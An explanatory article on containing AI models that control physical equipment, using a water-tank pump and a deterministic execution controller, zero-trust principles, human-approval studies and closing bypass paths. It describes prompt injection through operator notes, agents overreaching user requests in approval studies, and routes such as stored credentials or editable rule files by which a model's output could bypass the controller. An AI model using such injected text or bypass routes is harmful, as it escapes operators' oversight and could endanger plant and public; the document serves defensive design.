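# Zero-trust isolation of AI models from critical systems through a hardened execution controller

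## The model, the execution controller and the equipment

Zero-trust isolation through a hardened execution controller is a way of connecting an AI model to critical equipment without letting the model operate it. The model reads data and proposes an action. The controller, a separate and protected program, checks the proposal against fixed rules and the equipment's current condition, then either carries out the action or refuses it. The equipment can be a water pump, a circuit breaker or a robot arm, and the pattern works just as well when an AI agent proposes changes to database records.

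The AI model is the *recommender*, because its output is only a proposal. The *execution controller* is the program between the model and the equipment. Various authors call it a gateway, broker, guard or enforcement point. An *actuator* is anything that changes the world on command, whether a valve or a database write.

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical processes. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the industrial computer that directly runs a machine by reading sensors, computing, and driving outputs such as motors and valves. Where a failure could injure people or wreck the plant, engineers often add a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the PLC and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit.

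### One proposal, from model to pump

For example, suppose a water tank has a floor area of 50 m² and overflows when the level reaches 4.00 m. An inlet pump delivers between 0 and 180 m³/h. At full flow, or 0.05 m³/s, the level rises by 1 mm/s if nothing flows out. Every five minutes, an AI model reads the plant's data, including the operators' written notes, and proposes a pump flow. The level can rise by 0.30 m in that time, so a tank at 3.80 m would overflow after 200 seconds at full flow, before the model's next proposal.

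Suppose the level is 3.80 m and the model proposes 180 m³/h, based on a forecast of heavy demand. It sends a *command*, a short message in a fixed format that names the pump and the flow but includes none of the model's reasoning. The execution controller then reads the *machine state*, the current measured condition of the equipment, from the plant's own sensors and never from the model's account of it. It then applies the *admission rules*, which determine whether a command may go ahead now. Full flow from 3.80 m would raise the level to 4.10 m if nobody drew water, so the controller refuses the command under a rule that checks the predicted level one interval ahead. From 2.00 m, the same command would raise the level to 2.30 m at most, so the controller would admit it and pass the flow to the PLC, which drives the pump. After a refusal, a simple fallback controller runs the pump, an arrangement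 that control engineers call runtime assurance.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe the same route for software agents in three steps: propose, decide, execute. The model picks an action from a finite list of types. A checker with no language model inside it returns a verdict, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed action into the real call. They write the verdict as a function σ of the action type, its parameters and the context, with only two possible values, allow and deny. For the tank the context has to include the level:

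- σ(set flow, 180 m³/h, level 2.00 m) = allow
- σ(set flow, 180 m³/h, level 3.80 m) = deny

σ does not take the model's arguments for its proposal as input, so their persuasiveness cannot affect its decision. Bhattarai and Vu state the consequence as a theorem. If σ is deterministic and correctly implemented, and every action passes through it, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that σ denies. This is close to true by definition, and nearly all the engineering work is in making the conditions hold. The theorem does not rule out harm from actions that σ allows, such as a flow that the rules permit but that floods the cellar.

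Some systems connect a model to equipment without an execution controller between them. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) built an interface that lets an operator talk to a machine that spray-coats bundles of wire. A language model receives the request and chooses among three functions, which read a value, overwrite it, or adjust it by some amount. The chosen function connects to the PLC over OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial machines, and reads or changes the value. The model's prompt contains the credentials for the machine. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) observe in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* that the design has no safety check between the model and the PLC. Hofmann and colleagues do mention that a builder could add safety levels or human approval.

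Before moving to the real machine, Hofmann and colleagues tried fifty commands on a bench PLC with four parameters. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 48 right. In one of its two failures, it was asked to reduce the motor speed by 10 and write "Reset" in a text field, but it left out the minus sign and the speed rose by 10. Across the five models tested, nine errors came from executing a function wrongly, mostly because of a missing minus sign. Others came from running the same function twice, so that a speed meant to rise by 20 rose by 40. A check on format alone would have missed these errors, because each instruction was well formed and contained an unremarkable number.

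### Why an accurate model still counts as untrusted

A test score can't settle whether to connect a model directly to a pump, because the plant will produce inputs that the test did not include. This applies even to a good score, such as 48 out of 50, and to the higher scores that newer models may well achieve. The tank's model makes 288 proposals a day, or about 105,000 a year. If one in ten thousand is wrong, the model will make about ten bad proposals a year, and nobody will know in advance which ones they are.

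For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields from telecoms and defence to banking. A development lead in airline crew planning described outputs that are right eight times out of ten, with no reliable way of telling which two are wrong. An architect of driver-assistance systems, who works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, said that his field lacks the methods to make an assurance case at all. Testing falls far short of demonstrating such a low rate. A run of *n* hours without failure supports, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate no higher than about 3/*n* per hour, so a rate of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years of driving shared among the test cars. An engineer can avoid this much testing for a conventional pump program by reading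 it and working through its branches, but nobody can do that with the billions of learned parameters in a language model.

Test results also become outdated. The supplier may replace the model, or the plant may change while the model stays the same, for example when a pump wears or a new district joins the supply. Engineers call a gradual departure from earlier behaviour "drift". A defence architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues said his organisation is still working out how to detect it.

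The same architect described a test in which his colleagues attacked their system with *prompt injection*, text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. The system began producing output about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy he could offer was a full reset, which would erase everything the system had learned.

Bhattarai and Vu explain why training does not remove this vulnerability. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has looked up as one stream of tokens, the small units of text it processes. The markers that separate these parts are also tokens, so an attacker can write them into a document. The model can only use a passage's content to determine whether it carries authority, and the attacker controls that content. Bhattarai and Vu compare this with database attacks in which a visitor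 types a command into a form field. The lasting solution was to send commands and data through separate channels, and better inspection of the field's contents could not have replaced it. In the tank example, a sentence in the maintenance notes saying that the level sensor reads half a metre too high could be enough to make the model propose adding more water.

Bhattarai and Vu argue that using a second learned model to guard the first doesn't remove the weakness, because a guardian reading the same stream shares it. They concede that training and filters lower the rate of successful attacks. Their proof is only a sketch, and it shows only that some attack succeeds with a probability above zero, which could be very small. How much this matters depends on the installation. A model that saw only numbers from well-protected sensors would give an outsider far less opportunity to attack. It would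 still drift and be impossible to verify for all inputs, so there is a case for a separate checker even if nobody attacks.

### The reference monitor

The idea of putting a small checker between an untrusted program and everything it might access is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Guards, locks and encrypted lines could keep outsiders away, but they could not stop a malicious authorized user from writing a program that takes over the operating system. Designers had assumed a benign environment, so they had built controls to contain accidents. The panel saw little chance of making such systems secure by retrofitting them.

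The panel also put little faith in the hired attackers known as tiger teams. Every team it knew of had broken in. Anderson reasoned that if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown.

A recommender is in much the same position as that user. It has permission to work inside the system, it can produce requests that no one foresaw, and someone else may be directing it.

The answer that came out of this period is the *reference monitor*, a mediator between programs and the things they act on. It has to meet three requirements:

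- Every operation must pass through it.
- The programs it supervises must be unable to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to verify it completely.

Each requirement rules out a shortcut that a hurried builder might take with the tank. If the model's computer also holds a maintenance password for the PLC, some operations bypass the execution controller. If the model can edit the file that contains the admission rules, it can tamper with the controller. If the controller consults a language model before deciding, nobody can verify it. The last requirement also applies to everything the controller relies on. Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For the tank, this includes the rules, the controller's operating system and the level sensor.

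Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) why a protection mechanism should be small. Ordinary bugs are noticed when something stops working, but a flaw that opens an unwanted access path goes unnoticed because people in normal use never try that path. Someone has to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if the design is small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which access is refused unless there is a positive reason to grant it. An execution controller that follows this principle refuses any command that no rule permits, including kinds of command that the rule writers didn't foresee.

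### Zero trust

The reference monitor concept sets out the properties a checker must have, while *zero trust* concerns what the checker may assume about whoever is making a request. Older network security trusted everything inside a perimeter, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move around freely. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security specialists, publicised the case against relying on perimeters, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request when the network may already be compromised. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide completed in June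 2025, still builds on its concepts.

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets of zero trust, mainly with office networks and cloud services in mind, but each has a counterpart at the tank.

| Tenet, in brief | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service counts as a resource | The pump, the level sensor and the operators' notes each need protection |
| Secure all communication, whatever its place on the network | A message from inside the plant gets the same scrutiny as one from outside |
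| Grant access per session, with the least privilege the task needs | The recommender may propose a pump flow and nothing else |
| Decide by dynamic policy that takes account of observable state | The verdict depends on the current level as well as on the sender |
| Monitor the integrity and security of every asset | Operators know which model version and which controller software are running |
| Authenticate and authorise before access, and keep re-evaluating | Approval of a flow at 12:00 earns nothing at 12:05 |
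| Collect information and use it to improve security | Engineers read the log of refused proposals |

The sixth tenet applies most directly to a learned component. Under zero trust, a model's proposal goes through the same check even after a thousand sensible ones, when people will be tempted to treat the model's record as a credential.

NIST also divides access checks into roles. A *policy engine* decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. A *policy administrator* carries out that decision by opening or closing the path between the requester and the resource. Together, the engine and the administrator make up the *policy decision point*. The *policy enforcement point* sits on the path and lets traffic through or stops it.

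The recommender is the requester, and the pump counts as a resource since Rose and colleagues list actuators among the things an organisation may need to protect. The execution controller contains the policy engine, the policy administrator and the enforcement point. The engine is the code that evaluates the admission rules, the administrator is the code that turns an "allow" verdict into permission for a single command, and the enforcement point is the component that holds the only working connection to the PLC. A small plant might run all three on one machine, and NIST accepts implementations that merge the engine and the administrator.

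Rose and colleagues recommend placing the enforcement point close to the resource to keep the implicit trust zone as small as possible. They compare this zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted equally and the checkpoint can do nothing more about them. At the tank, the zone is whatever lies between the execution controller and the pump. A cable to a single PLC leaves little room for an intruder, but on a plant-wide network with forty other devices, every one of them would have a chance to command the pump.

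NIST's model fits the pattern imperfectly in one respect that affects the design. NIST's roles open and close connections, and the tenet on sessions allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". Five minutes at full flow is enough to overflow the tank from a level of 3.80 m, so the execution controller has to judge the content of every command separately. Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026), in *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that enforcement points placed in front of older equipment can often do no more than allow, block, segment or terminate communication. Such a device could confirm that a message came from the recommender, but could not judge whether 180 m³/h is a sensible flow. They add that a refusal, usually the cautious choice in an office, can deprive a physical process of control it needs. A tank that supplies a town can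 do harm by running dry as well as by overflowing.

### Containment in practice, and its cost

Some of the practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed justify trust in systems that contain AI by measuring outcomes in use, some by staged engineering and testing, and some by accepting a statistical margin of error. Bosch and colleagues named a further approach *containment-based trust*, which treats the model as fundamentally untrusted and places trust in the architecture around it. The interviews show this attitude clearly. A lead on a national government's digital platform spoke of "zero trust LLM", a rule that the language model never receives real personal data. A telecoms architect wanted separate AIs to generate code and guardrails, for the same reason that developers should not test their own work. The defence architect keeps factual data in a deterministic layer and confines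 the language model to interpreting it.

None of these is quite an execution controller. The government rule restricts what the model can read, whereas an execution controller restricts what actions it can cause. The telecoms architect's guardrails come from another AI, which could not serve as the core of a reference monitor. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety and asked mainly about software development, so the study is weak evidence of how common the approach is in factories or waterworks. It does show that engineers in quite different fields have arrived at the same division between an untrusted model and the trusted system around it.

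Bosch and colleagues call containment expensive because it requires duplicate models, more complicated infrastructure, segregated data and extra machinery to tie outputs to documented sources. This is their own analysis across the interviews, and they give no monetary figures. The closest firsthand account comes from an engineering lead at a retail bank that requires a human in the loop for every AI system and lets the AI only assist. He acknowledged that the safeguards slow things down, which the bank deliberately accepted to reduce risk. Bosch and colleagues treat his case as a partial example of "unnecessary friction", their term for safeguards that exceed what the AI has permission to do. They call the opposite mismatch, where the AI's authority exceeds its safeguards, pathological risk. They hypothesize that the right amount of containment depends on how much authority the model has.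 The interviews are consistent with this hypothesis but cannot prove it. At the tank, a model that only displays a suggested flow to an operator needs much less containment than one whose proposals reach the pump with nobody watching.

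## Deciding how much authority the model gets

Before writing any rules, a builder has to decide how far the model's output may get towards the equipment without a person's involvement. The five levels of authority, from lowest to highest, are read-only analysis, advice that a person carries out, commands that a person approves, commands that the execution controller carries out automatically within limits, and direct control. A plant can give one model different levels of authority for different actions.

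### The five rungs

In read-only analysis, the recommender receives data and produces forecasts, reports or alarms. At the tank, it might predict tomorrow's demand or detect that the pump is drawing more current than before. The execution controller accepts no commands from it, so the main worry is that the read connection might also carry writes. Some plants prevent this with equipment that passes data in only one direction. A wrong output can still mislead people, for example by sending a technician out at night for a fault that doesn't exist. This level of authority suits a model whose error rate nobody has yet measured on the plant's own data.

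A model that gives advice recommends a specific action, and an operator carries it out by hand. The execution controller still takes no commands from the model, but a careful builder sends the operator's commands through the same admission rules, so the controller refuses 180 m³/h at 3.80 m whoever issues the command. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation can still do any harm those rules allow. Advice needs no new connection to the equipment, and operators stay in practice because they still do the work. The drawback is the labour, since the tank's model makes 288 proposals a day, or 96 in an eight-hour shift.

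When commands need human approval, the execution controller holds each command the model writes until an operator accepts or rejects it. The controller has to show the operator the exact command that it will carry out. It also has to apply the admission rules both when the model proposes the command and when the operator accepts it, because the machine state changes in between. Suppose the pump is already running at full flow, nobody is drawing water, and the tank is at 3.60 m when the model proposes another five minutes at full flow. The predicted level is 3.90 m, so the command passes. If the operator accepts it three minutes later, the tank is at 3.78 m and the predicted level is 4.08 m, so the controller must refuse. A wrong command does harm only if it gets past both the rules and the operator. Approval suits actions that are rare, hard to undo, and dependent on facts that no sensor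 measures.

With automatic commands within limits, the execution controller decides alone, relying entirely on the admission rules. A wrong output can cause any harm the rules permit, such as wasted electricity, a worn pump, or a tank left nearly empty overnight. This arrangement makes sense when decisions are too frequent for a person to review each one and engineers can express the harm they fear in quantities the plant measures.

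Direct control means that the model writes to the PLC or replaces it. Either there is no execution controller or it forwards everything, so a wrong output can cause anything the actuator is capable of. The wire-coating interface that Hofmann and colleagues built is an example. Direct control is acceptable in a simulator, or on equipment where every possible setting is harmless. Comparing a few numbers with their limits takes an ordinary processor microseconds, which weakens the argument sometimes made that direct control is needed for speed.

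In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) describe an assistant for PLC programmers that gives a language model four levels of tool access. At the first, advisory level, the model produces only text. At the second, it displays program code on request. At the third, the engineer can send the code to a compiler, and at the fourth, the engineer can confirm its deployment to the PLC. They demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts coloured metal discs, but have not yet evaluated it quantitatively or on a second plant.

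Kersting and Benndorf's deployment step is a form of human approval, but the engineer approves a whole program, which then drives the machine without further approval. A whole program is much harder to check than a single pump flow. Successful compilation shows that the code is well formed, but they acknowledge that testing whether it does the right thing requires real hardware or an expert's review. They also found that the model needed more information than the lists of signals and labels provided, so someone had to explain where the disc magazines stood and which way the belt ran.

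### Consequence and speed

The worst physical consequence of a wrong command and how soon it would occur narrow the choice of how much authority to give the model. Both depend on the equipment, so using a better model doesn't change them.

A person can prevent harm only if they can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before it happens. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s travels 25 cm in the quarter of a second a person needs just to react to a light, so a supervisor with a stop button can't protect anyone standing that close. A tank filled to 2.00 m takes 2,000 seconds to overflow at full flow, or just over half an hour, which is ample time to step in. Filled to 3.80 m, it overflows in 200 seconds. An operator who takes two minutes to look up from another job, one minute to check the gauge and half a minute to stop the pump would be ten seconds too late.

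Making a command wait for the operator's approval avoids this race only if the plant is safe during the wait. If the pump is running at full flow with the level at 3.80 m, and the model proposes stopping the pump, every minute the operator spends on the request adds 6 cm of water. Commands that reduce a hazard should therefore not need approval, and a fallback controller has to keep the process safe while other commands wait.

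If the worst consequence is mild or easy to reverse, such as a database change that an administrator can undo from a backup, it is reasonable to let commands run automatically, almost regardless of how fast the consequence would arrive. If it is severe but slow, a person has time to check, and the builder should consider requiring approval. If it is severe and arrives faster than anyone can react, a person can still screen commands beforehand but can't intervene afterwards. The builder should then either limit the model to analysis and advice or show that the rules and an independent safety system would prevent the harm without human help.

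### The December 2025 guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies advise owners of critical infrastructure on these choices in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document groups uses of AI according to the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that sorts a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process.

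| Purdue level | What it contains | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators, such as the tank's level sensor and pump | Source of training data |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs | Small predictive models, for example to spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2, local supervision | Operators' screens and the systems that oversee one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
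| 3, site-wide supervision | Archives of plant data, systems that manage production | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business computers and networks | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't forbid other arrangements. But the agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because they can invent plausible falsehoods.

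In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the return when the AI's performance falls too low.

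The first two pieces of advice are in some tension. If problems escalate before operators notice, a person who is only watching will not stop them. The agencies address this by building in points where a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes in the state of the plant. This is better than general supervision because the operator knows when to look, but it still relies on the operator making a good decision at that point.

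### How well people check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, where they follow bad advice, as when an operator approves a harmful command.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers, a smaller but still large drop.

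An operator who can compare a proposed flow with a level gauge has an easier task than someone judging a mammogram, and other evidence also suggests that automation bias would be smaller. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Many of the positive results came from paid online participants with no stake in the task. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In an identification task reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public.

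Reliability makes the problem worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people monitored less well when a system was highly reliable. The tank's operators would be monitoring such a system. If one proposal in ten thousand is bad, an operator who sees 96 per shift will see a bad one about once every hundred shifts.

Training helps with only part of this. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen misses later made fewer errors of omission, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the others. A drill in which the recommender goes silent would therefore do little to prepare an operator for a confident but wrong proposal,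 so the drill would have to include bad proposals.

### What approval catches in deployed agents

The largest body of experience with human approval comes from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems that ask a person before taking some actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of such requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

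A 97 percent approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are for harmless commands. If 97 percent of the commands were fine, that rate would be right. The same users' rejection of 39 percent of the plans Claude presented is more informative. It shows that people do read requests and refuse some of them when the requests are rare and cover a whole plan.

Anthropic also ran a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, itself a learned model, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the checker as its new default, and the testers had less reason to care because they were not working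 on their own projects. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Human approval did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the required ones. They saw few requests, each with a plain-language description of the action's consequence. Their refusals depended heavily on how alarming an action looked. Twenty-seven of the 34 stopped the agent from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from making an unrequested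 call to the airport.

Another 35 participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the overreaching actions later came up for a decision, they approved 66.8 percent, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that decided every request case by case. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, and participants saw different requests depending on their rules. Still, it points to a risk in admission rules that end in "ask the operator", which postpone the decision to a moment when the operator may have less time and attention for it.

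Caution in reviewing code also doesn't carry over to approving agent actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61 percent. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more frequent approval without close review for six of the seven action types. The answers are self-reported and don't show why the safety-critical group differed, but they are evidence against relying on high stakes alone to make people careful.

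### When to ask a person

The number of requests is the easiest problem to fix. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first applies rules to refuse dangerous actions, then rules to admit low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. An execution controller can work the same way. Another method is to have people approve plans instead of individual actions. The tank's model could propose one pumping schedule each morning for an operator to review over ten minutes, and the controller would still check every flow during the day. This replaces 288 decisions with one, but the schedule can't respond to a burst main in the afternoon.

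The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with coding agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to a program were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny.

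An operator controlling the tank learns very little from the recommendation "set flow to 180 m³/h". The execution controller could also show the measured level, the level it predicts in five minutes, and the reading from a second gauge. None of these values should come from the recommender, and its explanation should not appear beside the approval button, because the operator might accept a fluent argument instead of checking the values. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to verify AI outputs with other instruments and their own senses, which here could mean going to the tank to look at the water level.

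Time also matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier results on time pressure conflict and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The builder can still make sure the check fits into the time available. If reading the gauge and the prediction takes one minute, 96 requests would take 96 minutes of every shift, and an operator with other duties will start to skip some checks.

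Operators' answers to approval requests shouldn't loosen the rules either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. An execution controller therefore shouldn't start admitting a command automatically because the operator has accepted it fifty times.

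### What a person adds

Even thorough admission rules can't account for conditions that nobody measures. An operator may know that a crew is working in the valve chamber, that the fire brigade has asked for full pressure tonight, or that the level sensor has given odd readings since the thunderstorm. For actions that depend on such facts, human approval is the best safeguard available, and it is worth adding to the rules even if operators catch well under 100 percent of unsafe actions. Decision aids can also improve human work overall. In the experiment reported in *Automation*, people with an aid responded correctly to 88.67 percent of events, compared with 83.68 percent without one, although they missed some events because the aid failed to flag them.

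Keeping people involved also helps them maintain their skills. CISA and its partners expect staff who rely heavily on AI to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments predict performance in complex workplaces, so the size of the effect in a real control room is uncertain. Pressing "approve" 96 times a shift gives operators little practice at running a pump. They would learn more from controlling the tank by hand for one shift a month, which would also test the return to manual operation that the agencies ask for.

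Human approval also provides accountability. The guidance holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and a named person who approves an action can explain it afterwards and answer for it. Accountability may also improve the checking, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. But this only works if the person could realistically have refused. An operator who gets a request every five minutes, has other work to do and has no independent reading can hardly prevent an overflow, even if they take the blame for it. Responsibility in that case belongs with whoever designed the approval step.

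### The tank's place on the ladder

At worst, the tank could flood a cellar or leave a town without water, and it can overflow within 200 seconds. If an operator had to approve every flow, the fiftieth request would come a little over four hours into the shift. At the error rate assumed in section one, the model would make about ten bad proposals a year. Operators would stop one or two of them if they performed like Anthropic's testers, or about six if they performed like Yan's participants. Neither figure transfers directly to a waterworks, but both are lower than the rule on the predicted level would achieve, since it stops every command that risks an overflow as long as the sensor and the prediction are right.

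The model should therefore be allowed to send flow commands at the tank automatically, within limits. This goes further than any use in the agencies' table, because a model that reads operators' notes is at least partly a language model and its output reaches a PLC on level 1. It is defensible because the execution controller, not the model, makes the safety decisions. The controller uses fixed rules and its own measurements, and calls the operator when it refuses several proposals in a row. A utility that finds this too bold could limit the model to advice or use the morning schedule, and would mainly lose some efficiency. It would have to choose one of these options if its engineers couldn't write a rule that captures the harm.

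Other actions at the same plant call for different levels of authority. Draining the tank for cleaning happens perhaps once a year, can cut off the town's supply, and depends on whether the reserve supply is ready. The model may propose a date, but an operator should approve the command after telephoning the people concerned. The model should not be able to send commands that raise the 4.00 m limit or disconnect the level sensor.

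## Closing every other path and identifying the model

The rule on the predicted level protects the tank only from commands that pass through the execution controller. A builder therefore has to find every other route from the model's output to the pump, close it, and confirm that it is closed.

### Listing the paths

The search works best backwards from the actuator. The tank's pump takes its speed from an electronic drive, which accepts settings from the PLC and from its own keypad. The PLC accepts writes from the operators' screens, from the engineering workstation where technicians edit its program, and from anything else connected over the years. The builder checks whether anything the model writes could reach any of these, directly or through other software. A model with no network route to the PLC still controls the pump if it can write to a database from which a scheduling program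 copies the day's flows to the PLC.

| Path | How the model's output could reach the pump | How to close it | Test from the model's host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control network | The host can open a connection to the PLC | A firewall that blocks everything not on a short list | Try to connect to the PLC |
| Engineering workstation | The host can log in and load a new PLC program | No remote login from the model's network | Try to log in |
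| Shared database | A scheduling program passes on a flow that the model wrote | Give the model a separate copy of the data | Try to change a row in the original |
| Vendor remote access | The supplier's support connection also serves the model's network | Open it only for agreed work, through an intermediary | Try to connect with it closed, then open |
| Configuration files | The model or one of its tools edits a limit or an admission rule | Keep the files where the model's account cannot write | Try to save a changed copy |
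| Stored credentials | A prompt, script or backup contains the PLC's password | Delete it and change the password | Search the host and try every credential that turns up |

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents that change business systems, adds to this list subagents (other agents that the model can start) and access tokens that a program inherits from its user. The paper points out that a check built into the agent's own software closes none of these routes.

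Some paths are missing from the plant's drawings. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which treats an unsecured radio link inside the plant as part of the network's edge even if no diagram shows it. A device with built-in AI could add another path. CISA and its partners noted in their December 2025 guidance that some industrial products now include AI features that may need an internet connection. A pump drive with such a feature would be a second recommender with its own route to the motor. CISA and its partners advise owners to make suppliers disclose these features and to keep control over switching them off.

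### Confirming that a path is closed

A firewall's rule list shows the intended restrictions, which may not match what the network allows. To check, a tester logs in to the model's host under the model's own account and tries each path. A failed connection doesn't prove that the network blocks the path, because the PLC may be switched off or the tester may have mistyped its address. The tester should therefore first confirm that the same connection works from a machine that has permission.

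Testing a live plant with ordinary network scanning can knock an old device offline, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Single connection attempts during a maintenance window, or against a spare PLC on a bench, are safer.

He and Yu ran a small test of this kind, making three attempts to reach a mock target without going through their gateway. The target rejected a caller that had a valid certificate but lacked the credential that only the gateway can obtain, and a caller without a certificate could not connect at all. They say that three probes do not cover every program able to change the target. Tests at the tank have the same limit, since they can confirm that the listed paths are closed but can't reveal an unlisted one. New paths appear whenever someone installs a modem or adds an account, so the list and the tests belong in the plant's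 procedure for approving changes.

### Segmentation, jump hosts and data diodes

*Segmentation* divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 defines zones, which group equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, the controlled paths between zones. The tank needs three zones: one for the model's host, one for the execution controller, and one for the PLC with its pump and sensor. One conduit joins the model's host to the controller and another joins the controller to the PLC, but none joins the host directly to the PLC. Many plants also have a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network that prevents direct connections between the office and plant networks.

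A *jump host* is a hardened computer in the DMZ that is the only entrance for remote access. A supplier's technician logs in to it with a password and a second proof of identity, then works on the PLC from there while the jump host records the session. The NCSC and its partners recommend opening such connections only when someone needs them. CISA adds that staff must get access promptly, because those who wait too long will set up their own unofficial connections. The recommender should have no account on the jump host.

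A *data diode* is hardware that passes data in one direction only. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other, with nothing that could send light back. Unlike a firewall, a diode has no setting that would let traffic through the wrong way.

One-way flow works well for supplying data to a model. The December guidance advises plants to push data out to AI systems, so that the AI has no persistent access to the OT network. If the recommender connects to the plant to read the level, its host needs a network route and a login, and a hijacked model can use both. In the interface that Hofmann and colleagues built, the connection the model used to read a machine's values also let it overwrite them. If a program inside the plant instead sends out a copy of the level, the flow and the operators' notes every five minutes, the model's host needs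 neither a route nor a login. The drawbacks are that the model cannot request a reading the plant did not send, and that its copy can be up to five minutes old, which is another reason for the execution controller to take its own reading.

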